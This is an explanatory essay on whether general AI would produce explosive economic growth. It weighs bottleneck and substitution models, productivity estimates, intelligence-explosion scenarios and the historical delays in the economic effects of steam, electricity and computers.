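
Suppose AI can do some tasks and people must still do the others. The gain in output then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At any value below one, production requires some of both inputs, however plentiful either one becomes.

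For an elasticity of 0.5 the formula is simple. Let *s* be the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI takes over, and *m* the number of times by which AI multiplies the amount of those tasks that gets done. If nothing else changes,

new output / old output = 1 / (*s*/*m* + 1 − *s*)

If *s* = 0.5, AI takes over half the economy. Doubling the work done there raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 82 percent. Even if that work becomes free and unlimited, output only doubles, because *s*/*m* falls to zero and leaves 1/(1 − *s*).

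In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) generalize this limit to 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller.

| Share of the economy that AI does free and without limit | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Extra growth a year if spread over 20 years | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Output at elasticity 0.5 if all freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks |
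|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times | 0.1 percent | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2 percent | 1.2 times | 2.25 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 3.5 percent | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 12 percent | 2.7 times | 100 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 16 percent | 3.6 times | 400 times |

The top two rows are Jones and Tonetti's examples. The first is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2 percent richer. The second is cognitive work, meaning anything somebody could do remotely with a computer. They suppose it accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, AI that did all of it for free would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

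That is a small gain from automating every desk job, and it depends heavily on the elasticity. With 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but those estimates measure how well capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole in an economy where people still do most tasks. They may not be a good guide to how far cheap legal advice can make up for a shortage of plumbers.

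Another large part of the disagreement, shown in the last column of the table, is whether workers move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. In the simple formula, they have nothing left to do. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks, which squares the gain when the elasticity is 0.5. If AI does 90 percent of tasks and everyone works on the remaining tenth, output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Over 20 years, that is growth of 26 percent a year instead of 12.

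Both versions are extreme. Accountants do not become good nurses in a year, and some never will, but over 20 years young people can train for different work from the start. Equipment is less flexible. An office tower, for example, is of little use for rewiring houses. The gain over two decades should fall between the two columns. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their version also exaggerates the gain because it assumes AI is infinitely productive at its tasks. If AI only raised the input to each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

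Even with bottlenecks, AI could have a visible effect on growth statistics. If AI came to do half the economy's tasks at no cost over 20 years, the simple formula implies that growth would rise from about 2 to 5.6 percent a year. That would exceed Nadella's mark of 5 percent for developed countries but remain far below 30 percent. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3 instead would add only about 1.5 percentage points.

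Bottlenecks also mean that most of the gain comes late in the process of automation. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 90 to 95 percent. If AI took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would look ordinary for a long time and then become very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that slow automation may delay a growth explosion without preventing it. Growth could therefore be moderate even after AI had taken over a large part of the work.

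### Automation without acceleration

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to research as well as production in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper's model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both, but bottlenecks may hold growth down until then.

Clancy illustrates the idea with an example in which growth of 2 percent a year requires finishing a vast number of research tasks, none of which can be skipped. Innovation keeps getting harder, so each task takes 1 percent more hours every year. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them retrain for the others. The extra people make up for the extra hours, and growth stays at 2 percent. Automation can continue like this for a century without growth speeding up. Growth explodes only if machines take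 over tasks much faster or end up doing all of them.

This fits the twentieth century well. Electricity and computers changed how almost everyone worked, yet US growth per head stayed close to 2 percent. Besiroglu replies that those technologies replaced people only in narrow parts of production and often required costly changes to everything around them, whereas AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. That difference is real, but it applies only to AI that capable. A system with gaps in its abilities would again require people to rearrange the work around it.

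Charles Jones has since developed the argument in two works. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. He thinks growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones reaches this conclusion even though he accepts that AI's abilities have grown very fast and will keep growing very fast.

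Jones and Tonetti test the idea against US history. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had improved as they did, they calculate that private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

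On Jones and Tonetti's account, automation produced most of the productivity growth of the last 70 years without making growth accelerate. The measurement behind this is shaky. Nobody has a record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them, a step they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost nothing.

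The second half of the paper runs the model forward, with automated research speeding up further automation. The long-run result depends almost entirely on whether the last few tasks are automated. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, output becomes much larger and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The paper's examples of tasks that may stay with people for decades are running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

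The past is little help in predicting which of these outcomes will occur. If automation continues at its historical pace, their paths look the same for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040.

### The formula behind the low estimates

Some well-known estimates of AI's effect are far lower than any of these. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years, a figure that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite against general AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded the same year with an estimate ten times as high. Both estimates multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost that AI saves there, a formula set out in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

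| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving on them | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of the value of such work | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Productivity gain over ten years (the product of the four) | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
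| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Aghion and Bunel triple one input, roughly double another and raise the third by half. None of these changes is extravagant, but multiplied together they raise the result by a factor of ten. Small errors in Acemoglu's inputs would compound in the same way if they all went in one direction.

There is some reason to think they did. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, note that Acemoglu's evidence on cost savings came mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Acemoglu took this as a reason for caution, since harder tasks might yield smaller savings. But both 2024 papers concern the AI of their time. Later systems can do more of the tasks and do them better, so the first three inputs should have gone up. Korinek, Jones and colleagues put the effects of far more capable AI into a similar formula for their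 extreme scenario. The MIT Stone Center calculates that productivity in that scenario grows by an average of 2.1 points a year over six years.

The formula is also a poor tool for judging whether general AI would cause explosive growth. Suppose AI affected every task, firms found it profitable everywhere, and it cut the cost of labour to zero. With labour's share at 60 percent, the formula would give a gain of 60 percent, or less than 5 percent a year over a decade. It counts the savings on work that people already do, but leaves out the extra AI workers that firms could then buy and the research those workers might do. Leaving these out is reasonable for a tool that helps people write emails faster, but for a machine that can replace the whole workforce, it omits most of what the two sides disagree about.

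### Whether a bottleneck means the AI is not general

Cunningham replies to Jones and Tonetti that, by his definition, an economy with such a bottleneck does not yet have AGI. He thinks models with bottlenecks predict modest growth because they put AGI decades away, and he wants to know why the modelers are so confident of that.

This is correct for the strict definition, and it holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes once machines do everything. The two sides mostly disagree about when machines will be able to do the last tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest case of a newer version of the Jones and Tonetti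 paper, and puts the difference down to automation coming earlier.

The reply fails on weaker definitions of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would count a sufficiently able AI as general even if it had no body and left all the physical work to people. If desk work is a third of the economy, the total gain in the table above ranges from 20 percent to a little more than a doubling, for elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5. Spread over 20 years, that adds between 1 and 4 percent a year. Someone who uses "general AI" in this sense can consistently expect it to arrive without explosive growth.

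Even under the strict definition, growth may be limited because customers want a person to do some of the work. People pay to watch human chess players although computers play better, and they may also prefer human teachers and therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would slow growth but not stop it. If people insisted on human workers for a quarter of everything, and the elasticity were as low as one third, output could still rise eightfold, provided that the rest of the workforce moved into those jobs. Cunningham adds that people have been choosing machine-made things over human ones for 200 years, including factory clothes over the local tailor's and recordings over local musicians.

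Trust is a harder problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource will be people's time to check AI's work. The first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Checking a year of independent work by an AI takes much longer. Catalini and colleagues warn against leaving the checking to another AI, because the two may share blind spots.

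Cunningham could answer that an AI equal to any human at every task is also equal to the best human inspector. But a hospital's directors might still refuse to rely on its inspections, particularly if they were liable for its mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that problems of this kind could well prevent explosive growth if humans still had to do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity was about one third. They consider both numbers pessimistic.

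### Whether fast automation can outrun bottlenecks

A different reply accepts that bottlenecks exist. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. They model research in several sectors that improve one another. For instance, better software helps people design better chips, which in turn help people write better software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation of other sectors produce a singularity, meaning runaway growth, within six years.

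This conflicts with Jones and Tonetti less than the titles suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case, people always do some tasks, but their share of all tasks shrinks towards zero. Whether growth explodes depends on a single number, which they approximate as

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × *x*) / 3

where *x* is the percentage by which the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year. The 0.5 is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own work, the 3 is the initial growth of total output, and the 1.43 comes from an elasticity of 0.3. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. The historical rate of automation is 1.7 percent a year, which puts Φ at almost exactly one. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, Φ is about two.

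Taken literally, this would put the US economy on the edge of an explosion already. That is a reason to doubt the precise figure, especially as *x* comes from ChatGPT's estimates. The timing matters more, and even with Φ at two, the explosion in the full model takes about 40 years because people remain essential for so long. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches it in six years because it begins with one kind of research fully automated. So the result depends on how quickly the share of work that only people can do is shrinking, and nobody has measured that well.

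Two papers from the autumn of 2026 look more closely at that rate within AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of effective research labour would yield 1.2 to 1.9 further doublings. Any figure above one means that progress would accelerate. If the estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

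*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how the process could stall. AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run, which allows more automated researchers, or by learning to do tasks that previously only people could do. If it gets cheaper quickly but learns new tasks too slowly, productivity rises quickly on the tasks it already does, but growth then slows because human researchers become the bottleneck. Growth would also stall if AI learned to do every research task but never got cheaper to run. The number of automated researchers would then stay fixed, and a fixed number cannot keep growth going as ideas get harder to find.

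Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that AI could sustain its own acceleration at about 50 percent through better software alone, 65 percent through better chip technology alone and 80 percent through making more chips alone. Making more chips, the likeliest of the three, also requires the most construction, machinery and waiting.

These figures all concern AI progress, not GDP, which would rise only once someone turned the results into products. The research loop may also be weaker than one would expect from the number of researchers. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. In their own model, AI brings new inventions to market faster, so each earns profits for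 a shorter time, and beyond a certain point firms respond by aiming for smaller improvements.

### Experiments, regulation and physical limits

Clancy doubts that growth would be explosive because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" that differ by industry, rather than one large obstacle. Crops take a season to grow. New medicines require trials, in which researchers must wait to see whether a disease progresses. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice does, because nobody has written down what a good electrician knows. Builders need planning permission, and doctors and plumbers need licences. People have only so many hours a day to watch entertainment. Some intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing, such as rival firms using ever better AI to take each other's customers through advertising.

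Besiroglu thinks enough research effort could shorten many of the delays. Engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and spend a year on the next design could launch dozens of designs at once. This would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. AI could also plan more informative experiments, replace some of them with simulations and predict which drugs are toxic before anyone takes them. The argument works well for rockets, but less well for experiments in which researchers must wait for a slow process to unfold. A hundred parallel trials of a drug against dementia still have to last as long as the disease takes to develop, unless researchers find an earlier sign that the drug works.

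On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite efforts to control them, rather than with nuclear power, which governments held back. They argue that the gains from AI would be so large that countries would compete to have it. They also point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules on using technology at home, where a government can see who is practising medicine or putting up a building. Clancy expects governments to rewrite such rules eventually, at the speed of democratic politics. He also notes a circularity in the argument that AI's benefits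 will overwhelm regulation, since the benefits would be that large only if AI were already very powerful.

Limits on energy and land look remote by comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, and that towns and cities cover 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if each dollar of output still needed as much energy and land as it does now, the world economy could grow nearly a hundredfold before using them up. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26 percent a year. The speed at which people can build is a tighter limit than energy or land. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year while it caught up with richer countries, and the highest rate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for a single year is about 15 percent. They think AI could help to double that rate, but no economy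 has grown that fast while inventing its own technology instead of copying it.

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections of this kind and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Clancy argues that several partial obstacles can together prevent it even if none would alone. Industries without obstacles might advance explosively, but their products would become cheap and soon make up little of GDP, as happened with food. The slow industries would then make up most of the economy and set its growth rate. Besiroglu answers that investors would put their money into automating the slow industries because doing so would be so profitable. Clancy replies that this incentive has existed for a century and that firms spend far more on research than they used to, yet growth has not sped up.

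That history supports Clancy's view as long as people remain essential to most industries. It is weaker evidence once machines can also do the work of electricians and nurses, because no earlier technology could. If such machines were cheap and legal to use, a large acceleration in growth would be hard to avoid, though growth could still fall well short of 30 percent a year. Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per head has tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2 percent annual growth and six years at 20 percent.

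## Why economic effects can come years after the technology

Clancy and Besiroglu argued about how fast an economy with general AI would grow, which is a separate question from when that growth would begin. Past technologies suggest the wait can be long. Economists have studied this delay mostly in general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. If general AI spread as slowly as those did, GDP figures would look ordinary for years after its invention.

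### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam power, including railways and steamships, had contributed to the growth of British labour productivity. Until 1830 it contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

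Much of that delay came from the engines, which burned so much coal that a mill beside a river often did better with a waterwheel. As late as 1830, British industry got about as much power from water as from steam. Steam became cheap only after about 1850, when factories adopted high-pressure engines. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1820 and by 1.9 percent a year at the end of the nineteenth century. On Crafts's figures, steam alone can explain only a small part of a rise that large.

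Electricity is the example people most often apply to AI, because of a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. As Neely (2026) recounts in *Still running on the shaft*, David dated the first effect on manufacturing productivity growth to the early 1920s, when electricity drove only slightly more than half of factory machinery, up from under 5 percent in 1899.

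A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But switching to separate motors usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would abandon an old one that still made money.

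The gain from electrification was large when it came. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, that half added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the country as a whole.

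In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Torsten Slok adapted this line in his 2026 remark about AI and the macroeconomic data. When Solow wrote it, firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by close to 3 percent a year for about a decade, before slowing again. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the initial acceleration of roughly one percentage point a year.

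Economists give several reasons why computers took years to affect the economy. For a long time, computers were a very small part of firms' equipment. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* adds that firms used early personal computers for only a small part of their work. Firms also had to reorganise, as they had with electricity. For example, a shop can gain much more from linking its tills to its warehouses and suppliers than from giving its accountant a spreadsheet.

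| Technology | Starting date | First clear gain in productivity | Delay | Largest contribution to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830s and 1840s | 60 years or more | 0.4 points |
| Electricity, US factories | 1882, first power stations | Early 1920s | 40 years | 2.5 points in manufacturing, perhaps 0.6 in the whole economy |
| Computers, US | 1951, first commercial machines, or 1971, first microprocessor | After 1995 | 44 or 24 years | About 0.7 points |

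These delays depend a good deal on the starting date, as the two figures for computers show. They also combine the time inventors took to make the technology good enough with the time firms took to use it well. If general AI has already arrived, only the second can explain a delay in its economic effects. Steam then looks like a poor comparison, because much of its delay came from improving the engine. Electricity is a better one, because factory owners could buy good motors for decades before most of them rebuilt their factories.

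As the last column shows, none of the three technologies added as much as one percentage point a year to the growth of a whole economy. Someone who cites electricity to explain why growth is still ordinary, but expects it to reach 30 percent a year, is using the historical record to explain the delay while ignoring the size of the effect.

### Reorganisation that GDP does not count

Part of the delay may be an error of measurement. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to train staff and redesign procedures. The results last for years, much as a new warehouse does. Statisticians count the warehouse as investment, and so as part of output, but they mostly leave out the training and the new procedures. The error then develops as follows:

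1. A firm takes people off their ordinary work to reorganise it. Their hours still count as an input, but what they produce does not count as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level.
2. When the work is finished, the same people go back to making things that the firm sells, and measured output recovers.
3. The new procedures raise sales further. Statisticians count the extra sales but not the procedures that helped to produce them, so they credit too much of the gain to total factor productivity.

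On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth 100,000 dollars a year. For two years, ten of them work on adapting the business to a new technology. Their work is worth what it costs, a million dollars a year, and the firm's buildings and equipment stay the same throughout.

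| Year | Employees on ordinary work | Output that statisticians count | Uncounted investment | True output | Counted output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $10.8 million | 0 | $10.8 million | $108,000 |

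Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, although the firm is producing as much as before. In the third year it jumps by 20 percent, while true output rises by 8 percent, or 0.8 million dollars. Even this overstates the technical gain. The new procedures cost 2 million dollars. If they have to earn 20 percent a year to cover interest and their gradual loss of value, 0.4 million of the extra 0.8 million is the return on that investment, and true total factor productivity grows by only 4 percent.

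Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to US spending on computer hardware and software and found that the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. The correction is large, but it built up over decades, so it amounts to a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year.

The J-curve can explain only so much, because uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. If firms devote an extra 1 percent of GDP to reorganisation this year, measured growth comes out about one percentage point too low. If they spend the same share next year, measured growth is about right. For true growth of 10 percent to look like 2 percent, uncounted investment would have to rise by around 8 percent of GDP each year. The J-curve therefore could not hide explosive growth for more than a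 year or two. It also could not hide mass unemployment, since the people doing the reorganising are employed. It could easily hide an early gain the size of those from electricity or computers, and some economists think recent US productivity figures show the curve turning upward.

### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that general AI is not a milestone, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because several slow steps separate an invention from its widespread use. They also expect people to remain in control of AI. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in both these senses. The term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each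 step, a suitable measure for it, and the things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Some of the causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation, meaning new products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | A system can do a task, but not reliably |
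| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety comes first where errors are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

Economic indicators appear only in the last row. If this scheme is right, GDP is a poor test of whether anyone has invented general AI, because invention is the first stage and GDP measures the last.

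Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discusses a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly. This caution also slows the technology's development. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, but developers can't gather experience in a dangerous setting until the system is safe enough to use there, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

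Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly." They were correcting many readers of their earlier essay, who thought it predicted that AI would stop improving. Some obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

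On this view, economic statistics that show little change are almost no evidence about whether general AI exists, but growth figures cannot easily count against the view either. When people who expect superintelligence ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will be much like 2025, but they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. Twenty years of ordinary growth would fit what they say, and a marked acceleration after ten years might also fit.

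Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a research organisation called STABL in November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI transforms society. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies are high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

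Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. When enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think sceptics should also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by allowing more of it to happen in computer simulations. The delay is therefore partly a matter of policy. Electricity's delay lasted forty years under the laws, prices and building habits of its time, and AI's could be shorter or longer.

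### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

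The gap between 53 and 16 percent matters because the wider measure includes people who use a chatbot only once a year, for example to improve an email. The share of working hours spent using AI is a better guide to its effect on output. Narayanan's slides, which draw on earlier and probably lower figures, put generative AI's share at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of US work hours, at a time when 40 percent of adults used it. He multiplies this share by a time saving of a quarter to estimate a rise in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percent.

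The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much Gallup's daily users could add to output. If 16 percent of employees used AI for a third of their hours and saved a quarter of that time, output per hour would be about 1.3 percent higher than without AI. This would be a one-time gain, probably spread over several years, and the economy's growth rate varies by more than that from one year to the next. So a technology that millions of people rely on daily may have no obvious effect on GDP while most workers use it rarely or never.

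Historians of technology tend to find this pattern of adoption familiar. Remarks to a history conference in November 2026, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring. But the surveys cannot show whether use is shallow because people are slow to change or because AI cannot yet do more of their work. Those explanations have opposite implications for whether general AI exists. If office workers had access to a system that could do their whole job but used it only a few times a year, slow-changing habits would have to account for a very large gap between what the system could do and what people used it for.

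### Whether AI could shorten the delay

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to help with its own installation, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, drafting new procedures and training the staff. Patel expects firms to take on AI workers more easily than human ones because of abilities like these. In the example above, the reorganisation took 20 years of employees' time. If AI did nine-tenths of it cheaply, the firm would have to spare only one employee for two years, or ten for about ten weeks, and measured productivity would hardly dip.

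Narayanan and Kapoor reply that greater ability will not remove the barriers to diffusion. AI can write a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the hospital's lawyers, insurers and nurses still have to accept them. The guide also describes how, in 2025, OpenAI had its own engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit its models into their businesses. OpenAI would have less need to do this if its models could install themselves. This is good evidence about the systems of 2025, but not about general AI in the strict sense, which by definition could also do the engineers' work.

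New firms may matter more than faster adoption by old ones. Arena Magazine's *the diffusion dilemma* argues that a technology's full effect can come decades late because firms often have to redesign themselves from the ground up. A start-up can organise its work around AI from the first day, like a manufacturer in 1920 who built a new plant instead of converting an old one. But it still has to find customers, money and licences, which a new bank or hospital cannot do in a few months.

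People also adopted generative AI faster than personal computers. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that nearly 40 percent of US adults under 65 were using it less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot costs nothing to try. Trying a technology is also easier than reorganizing work around it. Factory owners who attached a large electric motor to the old shaft were using electricity, but they had not yet redesigned their factories around it.

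The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that AI may be very different from normal technology. Slow early adoption would not settle the dispute, because a process that eventually becomes explosive can look slow at the start.

### Slow diffusion when potential output doubles every year

Cunningham uses an example to show how the effects could be delayed. He supposes that general AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, and that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year. Potential output is what the economy could produce if everyone already used the technology fully. If potential output stayed fixed, closing half the gap would take 20 years. Cunningham considers this rate a very conservative reading of research on how technologies spread.

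In the first year, potential output rises from 1 to 2, and actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap, rising from 1 to 1.035. In the second year, potential output reaches 4, the gap is nearly 3, and actual output rises by about 0.1. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for slower growth in potential output. The 59 percent figure comes from the standard production formula, assuming the whole labour supply doubles and nothing else changes. All the figures leave out ordinary growth from other causes.

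| Year | Potential output, doubling yearly | Actual output | Growth of actual output | Growth if potential rises 59 percent a year | Growth if potential rises 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3.5 percent | 2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10 percent | 5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21 percent | 10 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37 percent | 15 percent | 1.5 percent |
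| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56 percent | 23 percent | 1.9 percent |

Output nearly triples in five years even though the economy uses less than a tenth of what the technology could do. If the process continued, actual output would settle at about 7 percent of potential output and, like potential output, double every year. Potential output would have reached that level only about four years earlier. So when potential output grows this fast, slow diffusion puts actual output a few years behind but has almost no lasting effect on its growth rate.

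The 3.5 percent rate is less conservative than it sounds, because technologies usually spread slowly at first and faster later. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of US factory power 17 years after the first power stations opened. If they had closed 3.5 percent of the gap each year, they would have supplied 45 percent by then. Their early pace was closer to 0.3 percent a year. But using 0.3 percent in Cunningham's example only delays the result. Growth passes 8 percent in the fifth year, and output more than triples by the ninth.

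The assumption that potential output doubles every year matters far more. If potential output grew by 10 percent a year instead, which would still be extraordinary, the same slow diffusion would add less than 2 percentage points to growth in the fifth year and about 6 percent to output over the whole period. Economists could argue for years about whether AI had caused those gains. Potential output could double every year only if AI did almost everything that production requires, because bottlenecks would otherwise limit its growth.

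The example also assumes that the economy closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however wide it becomes. In the fifth year, this means adding more output than the whole economy produced at the start. Builders, electricians and managers would have to install about thirty times as much new capacity as in the first year. That might be possible if AI workers did the installing, because their number would be doubling too. If people still had to do an essential part of it, the fraction would shrink as the gap grew, and growth would be much slower than in the table.

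Anyone who accepts both assumptions should be surprised if GDP growth is still ordinary three years after general AI arrives, but not if it is still ordinary after one year. Someone who accepts slow diffusion but expects potential output to grow by 10 percent a year should not be surprised by ordinary GDP growth even after five years.

### Gradual effects and sudden ones

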